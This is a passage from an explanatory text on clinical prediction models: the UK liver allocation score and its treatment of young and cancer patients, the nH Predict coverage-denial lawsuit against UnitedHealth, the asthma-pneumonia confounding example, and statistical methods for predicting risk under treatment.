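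*The Lancet* published replies to the letter in July 2023, two of which are summarised in a reader's comment under Narayanan and colleagues' essay. Raj and colleagues argued that young people with cancer have more stable livers and do poorly after an early transplant because the cancer returns. Qu and Schmelzle pointed out that MELD, the severity score that the critics preferred, also has problems with cancer patients. Raj and colleagues' reply gives a medical reason for not rushing some cancer patients to transplant, but it is less convincing as a defence of the predictions, because the simulation kept each patient's liver results the same and changed only the cancer.

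### Changes to the models in 2022 and 2023

NHSBT had already revised the score before the letter appeared, re-estimating both models on 4 October 2022 after its monitoring showed that the score disadvantaged cancer patients. In April 2025, seven patient organisations asked NHSBT to say whether the change had achieved its aim, in a joint statement, PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025).

On 23 May 2023, NHSBT also set the weight for inpatient status to zero in the models for patients without cancer. Being in hospital therefore no longer affects these patients' scores, although it had been a statistically significant predictor. Two expert groups had discussed the change, according to the summary of NHSBT's monitoring report, which doesn't give their reason. One possible concern is that admission depends partly on doctors' habits and the supply of beds, so two equally ill patients could have different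 scores. The allocation policy that took effect in October 2025 still lists inpatient status as one of the 16 patient characteristics in the score, with no note that its weight is zero in the models for patients without cancer.

In September 2019, while updating its kidney and pancreas schemes, NHSBT also accidentally introduced an untested software change to the liver scheme that altered how many patients appeared in the rankings. It removed the change eight days later.

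### The Financial Times investigation

Most people outside transplant medicine first heard of the score in November 2023, when the *Financial Times* published an investigation into how it affected younger patients. Narayanan and colleagues describe the newspaper's main case, Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old woman with cystic fibrosis and other genetic conditions. She learned of the score by accident. Her own liver doctors knew little about it, and when she asked the health service to explain it, staff repeatedly told her she wouldn't understand. There was no appeals process, and her doctors could not override the score.

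Meredith then found an online calculator that the surgeon Ewen Harrison, a co-author of the 2023 letter, had built with his team. By entering different values, she could see how the score changed with a patient's age. She could do this without understanding the regressions, which undermines the argument that the score was too complicated to explain to patients.

Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the newspaper that patients under 45 could not score high enough for priority, however ill they were. NHSBT disputed this, saying that over the previous three financial years 133 people aged 17 to 39 had received a liver because the score ranked them first in the country. Another 285 in that age group had received liver-only transplants by other routes.

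These numbers show that Trivedi's claim was too strong. They don't show that the score treats younger patients fairly, because they don't include how many people of that age were waiting, how ill they were or how long they waited. More than two-thirds of the younger recipients got livers that the score didn't allocate, so the other routes are important to them, especially donation after circulatory death, where doctors can choose a patient the score ranks low.

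### Did the scheme save lives?

According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme*, the scheme aimed to gain more life-years from donated livers and reduce the number of people who die waiting. Allen and colleagues found that mortality on the waiting list was significantly lower in the scheme's first two years than before it (p < 0.0001). Survival from the date of joining the list was also better (p = 0.005), and survival after transplant had not worsened.

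The 2024 modelling study criticises the scheme but also reports that it lowered short-term mortality on the waiting list, and that shifting livers from younger to older patients made mortality equal across the age range. This is a serious point in the score's favour, because if older patients die sooner than their blood results suggest, the previous system gave them too little priority.

These results can't show how much of the improvement came from the score, because Allen and colleagues made a before-after comparison and NHSBT also replaced regional allocation with a national list in March 2018. Very ill patients in regions with few donors would probably have benefited from the national list under any sensible ranking.

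The later figures are less impressive. The monitoring report gives the proportion of adult patients who died on the waiting list or left it because their condition had worsened.

| Time since joining the list | Before the scheme | Since the scheme began |
|---|---|---|
| Within one year | 10% to 11% | 6% to 12% |
| Within two years | 12% to 14% | 9% to 14% |

The ranges cover patients who joined the waiting list in different years. Some groups did much better than patients had before 2018, but others did no better. The pandemic makes the comparison harder because NHSBT suspended the scheme's usual offers from late March to early July 2020, and four centres closed temporarily to adult patients the following winter. The report found no significant difference in survival one year after a transplant.

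The scheme therefore probably reduced deaths on the waiting list at first, and there is no sign that it harmed recipients. But the problem with age is not visible in a count of deaths, which weights the death of a 30-year-old and a 70-year-old equally. Survival at one year also does not measure how many decades of life a transplant adds. To find out whether the scheme gains more life-years, NHSBT would have to estimate survival well beyond the score's five-year limit.

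### Should a prediction decide who gets a liver?

In an earlier paper, *Against Predictive Optimization*, Narayanan, Wang, Kapoor and Barocas criticised the practice of making decisions about individuals by predicting their future, which they call predictive optimisation. They argued that it has recurring flaws and that institutions should reject it in many cases. One flaw is reliance on a proxy. The liver score uses survival over five years in place of survival over a lifetime, much as US care programmes used cost in place of need.

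Narayanan and colleagues are less hostile to the liver score than to most such systems, because livers are scarce, someone has to rank the patients quickly, and health is easier to predict than, say, future crime. Their main ethical complaint is that using a formula to maximise survival settles a moral question the public has hardly discussed. Trivedi told the *Financial Times* that younger patients had often been born with liver disease or developed it in childhood, while older patients' illness was more often linked to drinking and other habits. Many people would think this difference matters. Narayanan and colleagues do not say that it should, but they want the principle to be chosen through a democratic process.

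The reader who summarised the *Lancet* replies rightly objected that the old system also used a statistical formula and that any service short of organs needs some rule, so critics of the score have to say what they would replace it with. Narayanan and colleagues suggest three possible fixes: collect better data, adjust the ranking so that recipients' ages match what society considers fair, or remove age from the inputs.

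They dislike the third option, removing age from the score, because removing a sensitive input usually does little to fix a bad target. It might do more here, since age itself probably explains much of the gap in scores between the two age groups in the modelling study, which had the same median severity. But if older patients really are closer to death than their other results suggest, a score without age will underestimate their need, and more of them may die waiting.

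### The review and its recommendations

NHSBT began a formal review after five years of the scheme. British Liver Trust's *Your voice matters* (2025) invited patients to contribute and described the review's purpose as deciding whether to keep or change the scheme. In their joint statement, the seven patient organisations asked NHSBT to reconsider the weight given to age, count more of the years gained beyond the first five, have independent experts check the score, and include quality of life, which a score based only on survival leaves out. One patient, who received a liver at 39 after waiting more than three years, was too ill to work by the second year. Others had thought about suicide while they waited.

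PSC Support's *NLOS*, published on 29 September 2025, responds to a draft of the review's report and quotes many of its recommendations. PSC Support represents people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a disease of the bile ducts that doctors often diagnose in early adulthood. The draft recommended:

- a score based on need, including quality of life and clinical factors beyond UKELD
- an end to the use of age as an "unadjusted variable"
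- one system for chronic disease, cancer and variant syndromes, with extra points for certain diagnoses
- an appeals process
- a calculator that would let people see how the score works
- a simpler design that NHSBT could update quickly.

The first of these would stop basing the score on predicted benefit. The change would be smaller than it sounds, because the TBS already measures mostly need. The new score would measure need openly and define it more broadly than the risk of dying, so that poor quality of life on the waiting list would also raise a patient's priority. This differs from ranking people by quality-adjusted life-years, which can lower the priority of disabled people because it places less value on the years they gain.

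The plan has practical problems. According to the draft, there are no well-tested tools for measuring quality of life in this setting, and NHSBT had failed for more than five years to make some changes to the scheme that it had already agreed. PSC Support wanted those changes made before or alongside the redesign. It also asked that centres keep control of livers donated after circulatory death until the new system had proved fair, because some people with PSC depend on that route.

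In November 2025, NHSBT's statisticians were still working out what effect the recommendations would have, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Summary from Statistics and Clinical Research* (2025). In December, Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete and that implementation would begin. The two people he named to lead it were Ian Rowe, who co-wrote the 2023 letter about cancer patients, and Lisa Mumford, who heads organ donation and transplantation studies at NHSBT. Manas gave no date for a new score. The allocation policy that took effect in October 2025 still ranked patients on the main list by TBS.

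## Length-of-stay predictions in discharge planning and insurance coverage

Hospitals and insurers also predict how long patients will stay, to plan discharges and control costs. In late 2017, data scientists at the University of Chicago's hospital system began building such a model. The hospital planned to assign case managers to the patients most likely to leave soon, so that a lack of transport or home care would not delay their discharge. *Ensuring Fairness in Machine Learning to Advance Health Equity* (Rajkomar, Hardt and colleagues, 2018) and *A fairer way forward for AI in health care* (Nordling, 2019) both discuss the plan.

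The team started with clinical data, then added other information and found that a patient's postcode was one of the best predictors of length of stay. The postcodes with longer stays were in poor, mostly Black neighbourhoods. Giving priority to patients with shorter predicted stays would therefore have sent case managers mainly to patients from richer, mostly white areas. The team noticed this before the hospital used the model.

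The forecasts may have been accurate, since patients from poorer areas did stay longer. The team didn't know why. The patients may have arrived sicker, but if some stayed because nobody could arrange care at home, those were the ones a case manager could have helped most. Leaving out postcode might not have fixed the ranking, just as leaving out race did not fix the model that predicted cost. A better target might have been the number of days patients stay in hospital after their doctors think they are ready to leave.

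In Chicago, patients with long predicted stays would have missed out on help. When an insurer uses the predictions, patients with short predicted stays are at risk instead, because the insurer may stop paying when the predicted days run out. This is the central allegation in a US lawsuit about a tool called nH Predict.

### What nH Predict forecasts

Medicare Advantage plans are private insurance plans that provide Medicare benefits. The government pays the insurer a set amount for each member, so the insurer gains when members use less care. One large expense is care in skilled nursing facilities, where patients get daily nursing or therapy after a hospital stay. Traditional Medicare, the government's own plan, paid an average of $16,000 per nursing facility stay in 2023, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care*.

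Since July 2019, naviHealth has managed such stays for UnitedHealthcare, one of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers. UnitedHealthcare's parent, UnitedHealth Group, bought naviHealth in May 2020 and renamed it Home & Community Care in 2024, as Becker's reported in *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*.

nH Predict compares a new patient with a database of about six million earlier ones, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, a post in a newsletter critical of insurers. The company describes the output in UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), which it filed in February. The tool estimates how many days the patient will spend in the nursing facility, how much function they will regain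 there and how intensive their therapy will be. It also estimates their risk of going back to hospital, the help they will need after discharge, and where similar patients went next.

Some uses of these estimates are plainly helpful. If a patient will probably go home in two weeks, staff can order safety equipment and arrange home care in time. But the forecast also helps determine when somebody checks whether the insurer should keep paying. By the company's account, the process works like this:

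1. A care coordinator, usually a nurse or therapist, sets a date for the next review. The coordinator can use nH Predict to choose the date but has the final say.
2. By that date, the coordinator collects the patient's records from the facility.
3. The coordinator either approves more days or refers the case to a medical director, who is a physician.
4. The medical director decides whether the patient still meets Medicare's criteria. If not, the facility gives the patient a Notice of Medicare Non-Coverage, which says when coverage will end.

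About 1,500 coordinators work on continuing stays. The company has about 122 medical directors in all, so the coordinators largely decide which patients a physician reviews, and when.

The timing of reviews can affect coverage even if the physician never sees the forecast. Suppose a patient needs 28 days of care, every review goes to a physician, and one review in ten wrongly ends coverage. If the forecast is 24 days and the first review is on day 24, the patient has a 10% chance of losing coverage too early. If the forecast is 14 days and reviews follow weekly, the patient is reviewed on days 14 and 21, so the chance rises to 19% (1 − 0.9²) and the patient may lose more days. These numbers are invented, and the effect would be smaller if coordinators often chose review dates that differed from the forecast.

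### Who decides when coverage ends?

UnitedHealth Group told the court in its February filing that coordinators can approve care but only medical directors can deny it, and that the directors apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict. It also said that in May 2023 coordinators stopped using the tool for admission decisions. The evidence for this account is mostly written declarations that the company submitted with the filing, and no court has yet ruled on whether the account is accurate.

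*Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, filed in Minnesota in November 2023, now concerns eight patients. In *Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents* (Riebel, Asp and colleagues, 2026), the plaintiffs allege that nH Predict's "recommendations" dictate coverage in practice, and that the company disciplines or dismisses employees who depart from them. They say UnitedHealthcare ended coverage of Lokken's care after about 19 days, and of other patients' stays after 8 to 19 days. They also say one patient got no coverage for a nursing facility or any other care after hospital.

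Lokken was 91 and had broken his leg and ankle. His family paid for nearly a year of further care until he died, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered. UnitedHealth Group admits in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) that it did not cover the care he received after the denial, but it denies the allegations about how it uses the tool.

Short stays alone can't show which account is right, because a physician who examined each record carefully might also have ended coverage after two or three weeks.

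The third account comes from Casey Ross and Bob Herman, journalists at the health news site STAT, who investigated the tool in 2023 and obtained internal naviHealth documents. The documents showed that managers had set a 2023 goal of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the days that nH Predict projected. HEALTH CARE un-covered adds that staff who missed the target risked discipline, whatever the patient's own doctor thought.

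A Senate investigation offers some support for the claim that staff were pressured. In a July 2026 letter to UnitedHealthcare, two members of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) cited the subcommittee's 2024 report, *Refusal of Recovery*. The investigators had documented ways in which employees may have been pressed to follow a machine's recommendations, although UnitedHealthcare and two other large insurers all insisted that humans made the final denials.

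The company's description and the journalists' could both be true. A coordinator with a target to meet could refer patients for review as their projected days ran out, and a physician who had never seen the projection could then sign the denials. Physicians would issue every denial, as the company says, but the forecast would still influence which patients lost coverage and when.

### From a forecast to a standard

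Under the reported target, a gap between projected and actual stays counts as poor performance by an employee, although it is normally a sign that the forecast was wrong. This is an example of Goodhart's law. One per cent of a 15-day stay is less than four hours, so the goal only makes sense as an average over many patients. Even then, a coordinator whose patients are recovering slowly has a reason to look for stays to shorten.

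Suppose five patients have the same inputs to a model but need 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 days of care. If past patients were similar and got all the care they needed, the model will predict the average, 20 days, for each of them. That forecast is good for planning how many beds a facility will need. Used as a limit on coverage, it would leave the patient who needs 25 days without coverage for the last 5, and the patient who needs 30 without coverage for the last 10.

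Ending coverage on the predicted day would also change the data. The five stays would now last 10, 15, 20, 20 and 20 days, an average of 17. If the developer retrained the model on them, it would predict 17 days for the next group. Ending coverage at that point would lower the average to 15.2, although patients needed just as much care as before. The predictions would be self-fulfilling and would seem more accurate, because three of the five stays would match the prediction exactly instead of one. No public evidence shows whether nH Predict has been through this cycle, but anyone who retrains a model on stays that the model helped to shorten runs this risk.

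Past lengths of stay reflect payment rules and insurers' decisions as well as patients' needs. Traditional Medicare covers the first 20 days in a skilled nursing facility in full but charges patients a daily fee from day 21 to day 100. A patient who can't afford the fee has a reason to leave by day 20, even if they still need care. Medicare also pays the facility by the day, which gives it a reason to keep some patients longer than necessary. Other stays were shorter because insurers refused to cover more days. An average of all these stays may therefore be too long for some patients and too short for others, and a larger database would not correct this problem.

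Medicare covers a stay in a skilled nursing facility if, among other conditions, the patient needs skilled nursing or rehabilitation every day and, as a practical matter, can get it only as an inpatient there. To apply this test, someone has to look at the patient's present condition rather than rely on an average. A length-of-stay forecast doesn't predict how the patient would do if discharged at different times, so it can't show what they would gain from another week in the facility.

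### Why a 90% reversal rate is not a 90% error rate

The most repeated claim about nH Predict, that it has a 90% error rate, comes from the lawsuit. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, the plaintiffs allege that patients won about 90% of appeals against these denials, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed.

If the 0.2% is a share of denials, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals. Nobody has reconsidered the other 9,980, so the error rate could be anywhere from 0.18%, if all of those were correct, to 99.98%, if all were wrong. The reversal rate can't narrow this range, because the people who appeal are not a random sample. They may have stronger cases or more determined relatives, and some people who were wrongly denied may be too ill to appeal.

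A reversal rate also doesn't measure the forecast's accuracy. That would require comparing the projected days with how long patients stayed or, better, how long they needed to stay.

The US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) gives firmer figures on refusals of admission in *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), which covers requests for skilled nursing care in June 2024. The 19 insurers in the review refused 12% of requests. Patients or their providers appealed 18% of the refusals, and the insurers reversed 95% of those appealed. Care providers, who earn money from these stays, had asked for a closer look at such decisions, according to LeadingAge's *New OIG Findings Underscore Barriers to SNF Care in Medicare Advantage*.

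Out of 1,000 refusals, that makes 180 appeals and 171 reversals. If the reversals were right, at least 17% of the original refusals were wrong, and the true share could be as high as 99%. Even the lower figure means that at least one in six refused patients should have been admitted without having to appeal. UnitedHealthcare reversed 99.7% of the refusals its members appealed. A rate that high suggests that something is wrong with the first review, whether or not it uses an algorithm.

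### Did denials rise because of the tool?

UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 8.7% in 2019 to 22.7% in 2022, according to the Senate figures that the plaintiffs quote. Its denial rate for skilled nursing facilities alone was 12.6% in 2022. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that this rate had more than doubled in the two years after UnitedHealth Group bought naviHealth.

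The plaintiffs treat the increase as evidence against nH Predict, but the tool and the contractor arrived at the same time, so a before-after comparison can't separate their effects. The Senate figures also concern requests for admission, while most of the plaintiffs' complaints are about coverage that ended during a stay. The figures also combine skilled nursing facilities with inpatient rehabilitation facilities and long-term acute care hospitals, and the company says it doesn't use nH Predict in the latter two.

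The inspector general's June 2024 figures make it harder to attribute refusals of admission to the tool. The rates for the other two kinds of facility come from a companion report, summarised in *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials* (Becker's).

| Type of facility | Requests that naviHealth refused | Use of nH Predict for admissions, according to the company |
|---|---|---|
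| Long-term acute care hospital | 73% | Not used |
| Inpatient rehabilitation facility | 68% | Not used |
| Skilled nursing facility | 14% | Coordinators stopped in May 2023 |

If the company's account is accurate, naviHealth refused the most requests where it did not use the tool. UnitedHealthcare's refusal rate for skilled nursing facilities also barely changed after coordinators reportedly stopped using it, from 12.6% in 2022 to 12.9% in June 2024. These figures suggest that the refusals stem from how naviHealth and the insurers apply coverage criteria. naviHealth refused 14% of requests for skilled nursing facilities, compared with 11% when insurers handled requests themselves and 9% for other contractors. The comparison does not adjust for how ill the patients were.

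None of this refutes the main allegation against nH Predict, which is about when coverage ends. To test it, researchers would need the projected and actual length of each stay, the dates of reviews and notices, and the results of appeals. The senators asked UnitedHealthcare for some of this in July 2026, including the average stay before a notice and the number of patients who won an appeal and then received another notice.

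### The case so far

No court has ruled on whether UnitedHealth used nH Predict to deny care. In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because the federal Medicare Act overrides the state laws behind them. He let the claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith continue. These depend on whether UnitedHealth kept the promise in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make coverage decisions. In June 2025, he confirmed that the contract claims covered only breaches of the plan documents' terms.

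The company then proposed to start with the narrower question of whether it had used nH Predict in place of physicians in the named patients' cases. The court refused, and the two sides went on arguing over documents. On 9 March 2026, Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins largely sided with the plaintiffs in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026). She told the company to hand over material on:

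- how nH Predict works, what its developers wanted it to do and whether they designed it to replace physicians' decisions
- the savings the company expected on post-hospital care when it bought naviHealth
- the performance reviews, pay and discipline of coordinators and medical directors
- the work of the company's internal AI Review Board.

The third item should show whether the company enforced a 1% target, and how. But Elkins did not make the company produce the tool's data, rules or source code, which she considered irrelevant to the contract claims. The plaintiffs may therefore learn a lot about how staff used the forecasts but be unable to test their accuracy. She also left the question of whether the tool makes coverage decisions for later in the case. Hilton's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim* reports that the company got until 29 April to produce the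 documents. ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit* notes that material exchanged at this stage will not be publicly available.

One of the plaintiffs' theories is that members overpaid for their insurance because they did not get the review by professionals they had been promised (*Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion*, 2026). UnitedHealth wanted to respond with the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices that a regulator has approved. On 1 September, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) allowed the company to add this defence.

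The next major decision will be whether the case can proceed as a class action on behalf of all affected members. The *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), issued in May by the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to request this and required the case to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. Those dates may have changed, since Georgetown Law's list of filings includes another scheduling order on 18 September. The list includes no ruling on the merits or on class certification.

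### Rules on insurers' use of algorithms

Federal rules already address the practice the plaintiffs describe. A regulation that the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) issued in April 2023, which applies to coverage from 2024, requires Medicare Advantage insurers to base decisions about medical necessity on the individual patient's circumstances, including medical history, the treating doctor's recommendations and clinical notes.

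In *Frequently Asked Questions related to Coverage Criteria and Utilization Management Requirements* (2024), CMS says that an insurer may use software to help predict a length of stay but can't end coverage based on that prediction alone. The insurer must first reassess the patient and find that they no longer need that level of care. The guidance does not clearly prohibit insurers from using the prediction to schedule the reassessment, or from judging staff by how closely stays match it.

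Several states have gone further. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, allows only a licensed physician or other qualified health professional to deny care as medically unnecessary. It also requires an insurer's software to use the patient's own clinical history and not rely solely on group data. Texas and Maryland brought in restrictions in 2025, and an Arizona law requiring a medical director to review denials individually took effect in July 2026. These laws probably do little for patients like Lokken, because the Medicare Act overrides most state regulation of Medicare Advantage plans.

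Enforcing these rules depends on knowing how insurers make decisions in practice. HHS OIG recommended that CMS regularly collect data on individual requests, including the type of service and the contractor involved. It also made three recommendations about refused requests for skilled nursing facilities, but CMS did not explicitly accept or reject them. In November 2026, UnitedHealth published a review of how its insurance arm develops the medical policies that inform approvals and denials. *UnitedHealth audit of insurer policies ducks question of denials* (Pifer Parduhn, 2026) reports that the review found minor problems but did not examine how staff apply the policies to patients.

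## The pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low risk

Past stays in nursing facilities partly reflect what insurers agreed to pay for. Past deaths also depend on how doctors treated the patients, so effective treatment can make a dangerous condition look safe in the data. The best-known example comes from a US project in the 1990s to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that doctors could treat the low-risk ones at home. One of its models produced the rule that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia.

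### A rule that was true of the data

Pneumonia caused more than 900,000 US hospital admissions in 1987. Treating mild cases at home would cost less, and most patients would be more comfortable there. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight models for finding these cases, including a logistic regression, a neural network and a system that produced if-then rules. The researchers used the records of 14,199 adults admitted to 78 hospitals, about 11% of whom died. Each record included 46 facts about the patient, such as age, blood results and any history of asthma. The researchers built the models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352.

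Their main test was how many patients died among those a model rated most likely to survive. Of the 30% each model rated safest, fewer than 1.5% died. The eight models performed similarly on this measure, with error rates always within one percentage point of each other.

The asthma rule comes from *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015), whose lead author had worked on the original project. The rule-based system correctly found that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients. Hospitals usually admitted these patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that their death rate fell below the average. Caruana (2017) added in a lecture that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner. A hospital that sent asthma patients with pneumonia home because of their low predicted risk would have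 taken away the intensive care that made the risk low.

On another pneumonia dataset, the neural network had an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, but the team decided the network was too risky to use on patients. It had almost certainly learned the asthma pattern too. The team knew several ways to correct that, but nobody could tell what else the network had learned. If pregnant women also received especially intensive treatment, for example, it might have rated them as safe to send home. The team chose logistic regression instead. That model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but in a single coefficient that anyone could see and change.

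Caruana and his co-authors reanalysed the data on the 14,199 patients using a generalised additive model. This kind of model uses a separate graph to show how risk changes with each feature, then adds up the contributions. Their preferred version also included ten pairs of features, such as age combined with cancer.

| Model | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 |
| Random forest (many decision trees combined) | 0.846 |
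| LogitBoost (many simple models added in sequence) | 0.849 |
| Generalised additive model | 0.854 |
| Generalised additive model with pairs | 0.858 |

The new model also rated asthma patients as lower risk. It did the same for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, which the original team had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspected that earlier and more aggressive care explained these results too.

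### Risk under past care and risk under each treatment

Cooper and colleagues had acknowledged a weakness in their approach. It assumed that a patient with a very low risk of dying in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. They needed this assumption because their database contained only hospital patients. Randomising patients to hospital or home would have been unethical because it would have sent some severely ill patients home. They proposed randomising doctors instead, giving the tool to only some of them and comparing outcomes between the two groups' patients.

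The assumption may be reasonable for many patients. *A Prediction Rule to Identify Low-Risk Patients with Community-Acquired Pneumonia* (Fine, Auble and colleagues, 1997) also derived its rule from 14,199 inpatients, and later studies found that using the rule benefited patients. But the assumption fails for patients whose risk is low because of treatment they would not get at home.

Write X for a patient's recorded features and s for the share of past patients with those features who received a treatment. An ordinary model estimates

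P(death | X) = s × P(death | X, treated) + (1 − s) × P(death | X, untreated).

A treatment decision depends instead on the risk under each option:

P(death if treated | X) and P(death if untreated | X).

P(death | X, untreated) is the risk of death among patients with features X whom doctors chose not to treat. P(death if untreated | X) is the risk among all patients with features X if none of them were treated. The two are equal only if treated and untreated patients with the same features are otherwise alike.

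Suppose they were alike, and consider 100 pneumonia patients with asthma and 900 without. All the figures are invented.

| | Asthma | No asthma |
|---|---|---|
| Given intensive care in the past | 90% | 10% |
| Risk of death with intensive care | 5% | 6% |
| Risk of death without it | 25% | 11% |
| Risk of death under past care | 7% | 10.5% |
| Reduction in risk from intensive care | 20 points | 5 points |

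An ordinary model predicts risk under past care, which is 7% for asthma patients and 10.5% for the others, so the asthma patients seem safer. If the hospital then moves its 90 intensive care places from asthma patients to the others, deaths among asthma patients rise from 7 to 25. The move prevents only 4.5 deaths in the other group, so total deaths rise by 13.5. Ranking the groups by their risk without intensive care (25% and 11%), or by how much intensive care reduces that risk, correctly puts asthma patients first.

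The ordinary model would be perfectly calibrated in a test on past patients, so the harm would appear only after the hospital changed its care. The ordinary prediction, 7%, is the right one for other purposes, such as an insurer's forecast of deaths under the usual care. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, calls the pneumonia model good for health insurers but says it needs repair before doctors use it to choose treatment.

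### What a prediction under intervention requires

A patient's prognosis can vary greatly with the treatment assumed. *Prediction meets causal inference* (van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues, 2020) shows this with data on 2,045 Dutch patients who started dialysis, 749 of whom later received a kidney transplant. It gives four estimates of the ten-year prognosis of a 50-year-old starting haemodialysis.

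| Outcome within ten years | Chance |
|---|---|
| Dying, if nobody received a transplant | 59% to 62% |
| Dying, with transplants given as in the past | 43% |
| Dying before receiving a transplant | 34% |
| Staying alive without a transplant | 5% |

Only the first is a prediction under intervention. For many published models, it is unclear which question they answer. In a review that the paper cites, five of 16 models for predicting death on dialysis came with no explanation of how their developers had handled transplants.

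Estimating the first figure from patient records requires three assumptions:

- No unmeasured confounding: the data include enough of the factors that influenced both treatment and outcome to correct for them.
- Positivity: some patients of every type had the treatment and some did not.
- Consistency: patients who went without the treatment in reality had the same outcomes as they would have had if it were unavailable to everyone.

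The pneumonia database failed the second requirement completely for the choice between hospital and home, because it contained no patients treated at home. No statistical method could have recovered the death rate for home treatment from it. The data couldn't directly confirm that asthma patients would have done badly at home, although what doctors know about asthma makes it very likely. Cooper and his colleagues planned to use another study that included patients treated in hospital and at home. That would have helped with positivity but made confounding a bigger concern, because doctors send home the patients who look well and may not record everything that made them look well.

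### Fitting the predictions

One common method is to weight the patients. Suppose 200 patients have the same values for all of a model's inputs, but 100 of them are severely breathless. Doctors treat 80 of the breathless patients and 20 of the others. Of the untreated patients, 8 of the 20 who are breathless die and 8 of the 80 others die, so the death rate among the untreated is 16%.

This understates the risk without treatment, because most untreated patients were the healthier ones. Only one in five breathless patients went untreated, so each untreated breathless patient should count five times, giving 40 deaths per 100. Each of the other untreated patients should count 1.25 times, giving 10 deaths per 100. The estimated risk without treatment is then 50 out of 200, or 25%. If nobody recorded breathlessness, the researchers couldn't calculate these weights and would be left with the estimate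 of 16%.

Another method, the g-formula, models how treatment and other features affect the outcome, then simulates what would happen if everyone, or no one, were treated. A third method takes the treatment effect from outside research, ideally randomised trials, and uses it as a fixed value in the prediction model.

In *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention*, Sperrin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used the third method with the records of 4 million people in the UK. Their example is a 65-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes and a systolic blood pressure of 140, whose doctor is considering drugs to lower it.

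| Model | Ten-year cardiovascular risk with the drugs | Without the drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 17.7% | 15.3% |
| Treatment effect fixed from outside research | 12.8% | 17.3% |
| The same model three months later, with her pressure down to 120 | 11.1% | 15.0% |
| Model that keeps using her pressure before treatment | 13.0% | 17.5% |

The ordinary model makes the drugs look harmful, like the New Zealand model that predicted a higher risk for people taking them. Fixing the treatment effect corrects this at the first visit, but at the second the model counts the benefit twice, once because she takes the drugs and again because her blood pressure has fallen. The last model avoids this by using her earlier blood pressure at both visits, so its estimates stay the same.

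### Checking predictions about care that patients did not receive

Researchers can't use the usual methods to test a prediction of what a patient's risk would be without treatment, because nobody knows how the treated patients would have done without it. Keogh and van Geloven (2023), in *Prediction under interventions*, cite a review in which none of 13 studies of such predictions had assessed how well the predictions performed.

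Their own solution is to follow each patient only until their treatment departs from the one assumed, then weight the remaining patients to represent everybody. Simply comparing the predictions with the outcomes of patients who happened to follow the assumed treatment is misleading, for the same reason as the 16% in the example. In simulations that deliberately broke the method's assumptions, it was still less biased than the simple comparison in 58 of 64 cases.

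They applied it to 43,190 people on the US liver transplant waiting list. The average predicted risk of dying or becoming too ill for the list within three years was 54.1% without a transplant and 11.7% with one. Both averages were close to the weighted outcomes. The model ranked patients fairly well by their risk without a transplant, with a c-index (a version of the AUROC for survival times) of 0.749. For risk after a transplant, the c-index was 0.561, not much better than guessing. A ranking by predicted benefit would therefore depend mostly on the prediction without a transplant, as the UK liver score does. The UK score went wrong for cancer patients in that same prediction.

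Large datasets don't guarantee a useful check. When Sperrin and colleagues tried Keogh and van Geloven's method on one of their models, the model appeared miscalibrated. But a small part of the sample carried most of the statistical weight, which suggested that too few people had followed the assumed treatment. The treatment effects the team estimated from the same data were also in the wrong direction, which suggests that confounding remained. The poor result could reflect a fault in the check, in the model or in both. The model did better on the standard tests, but those results depended on the outside treatment effects being right.

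The correction can also make little difference. *Predicting disease progression under a "treatment-naive" counterfactual scenario* (Zugna, Destefanis and colleagues, 2026) studied 710 men with prostate cancer in Turin, 302 of whom had their prostate removed within six months of diagnosis, and used the g-formula to simulate what would have happened without those operations. In this simulated group, a model refitted to predict the spread of the cancer had an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.83 for the ordinary model, and calibration was similar.

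This result is reassuring only if the simulation was realistic. Cancer spread within five years in only 48 men, so the effect of surgery was very uncertain. Men who had surgery also had a 61% lower rate of death from other causes. Removing a prostate is unlikely to do that, and it's more likely that surgeons chose fitter men. The simulation treated the difference as an effect of surgery, and a test on simulated patients can't reveal such a mistake.

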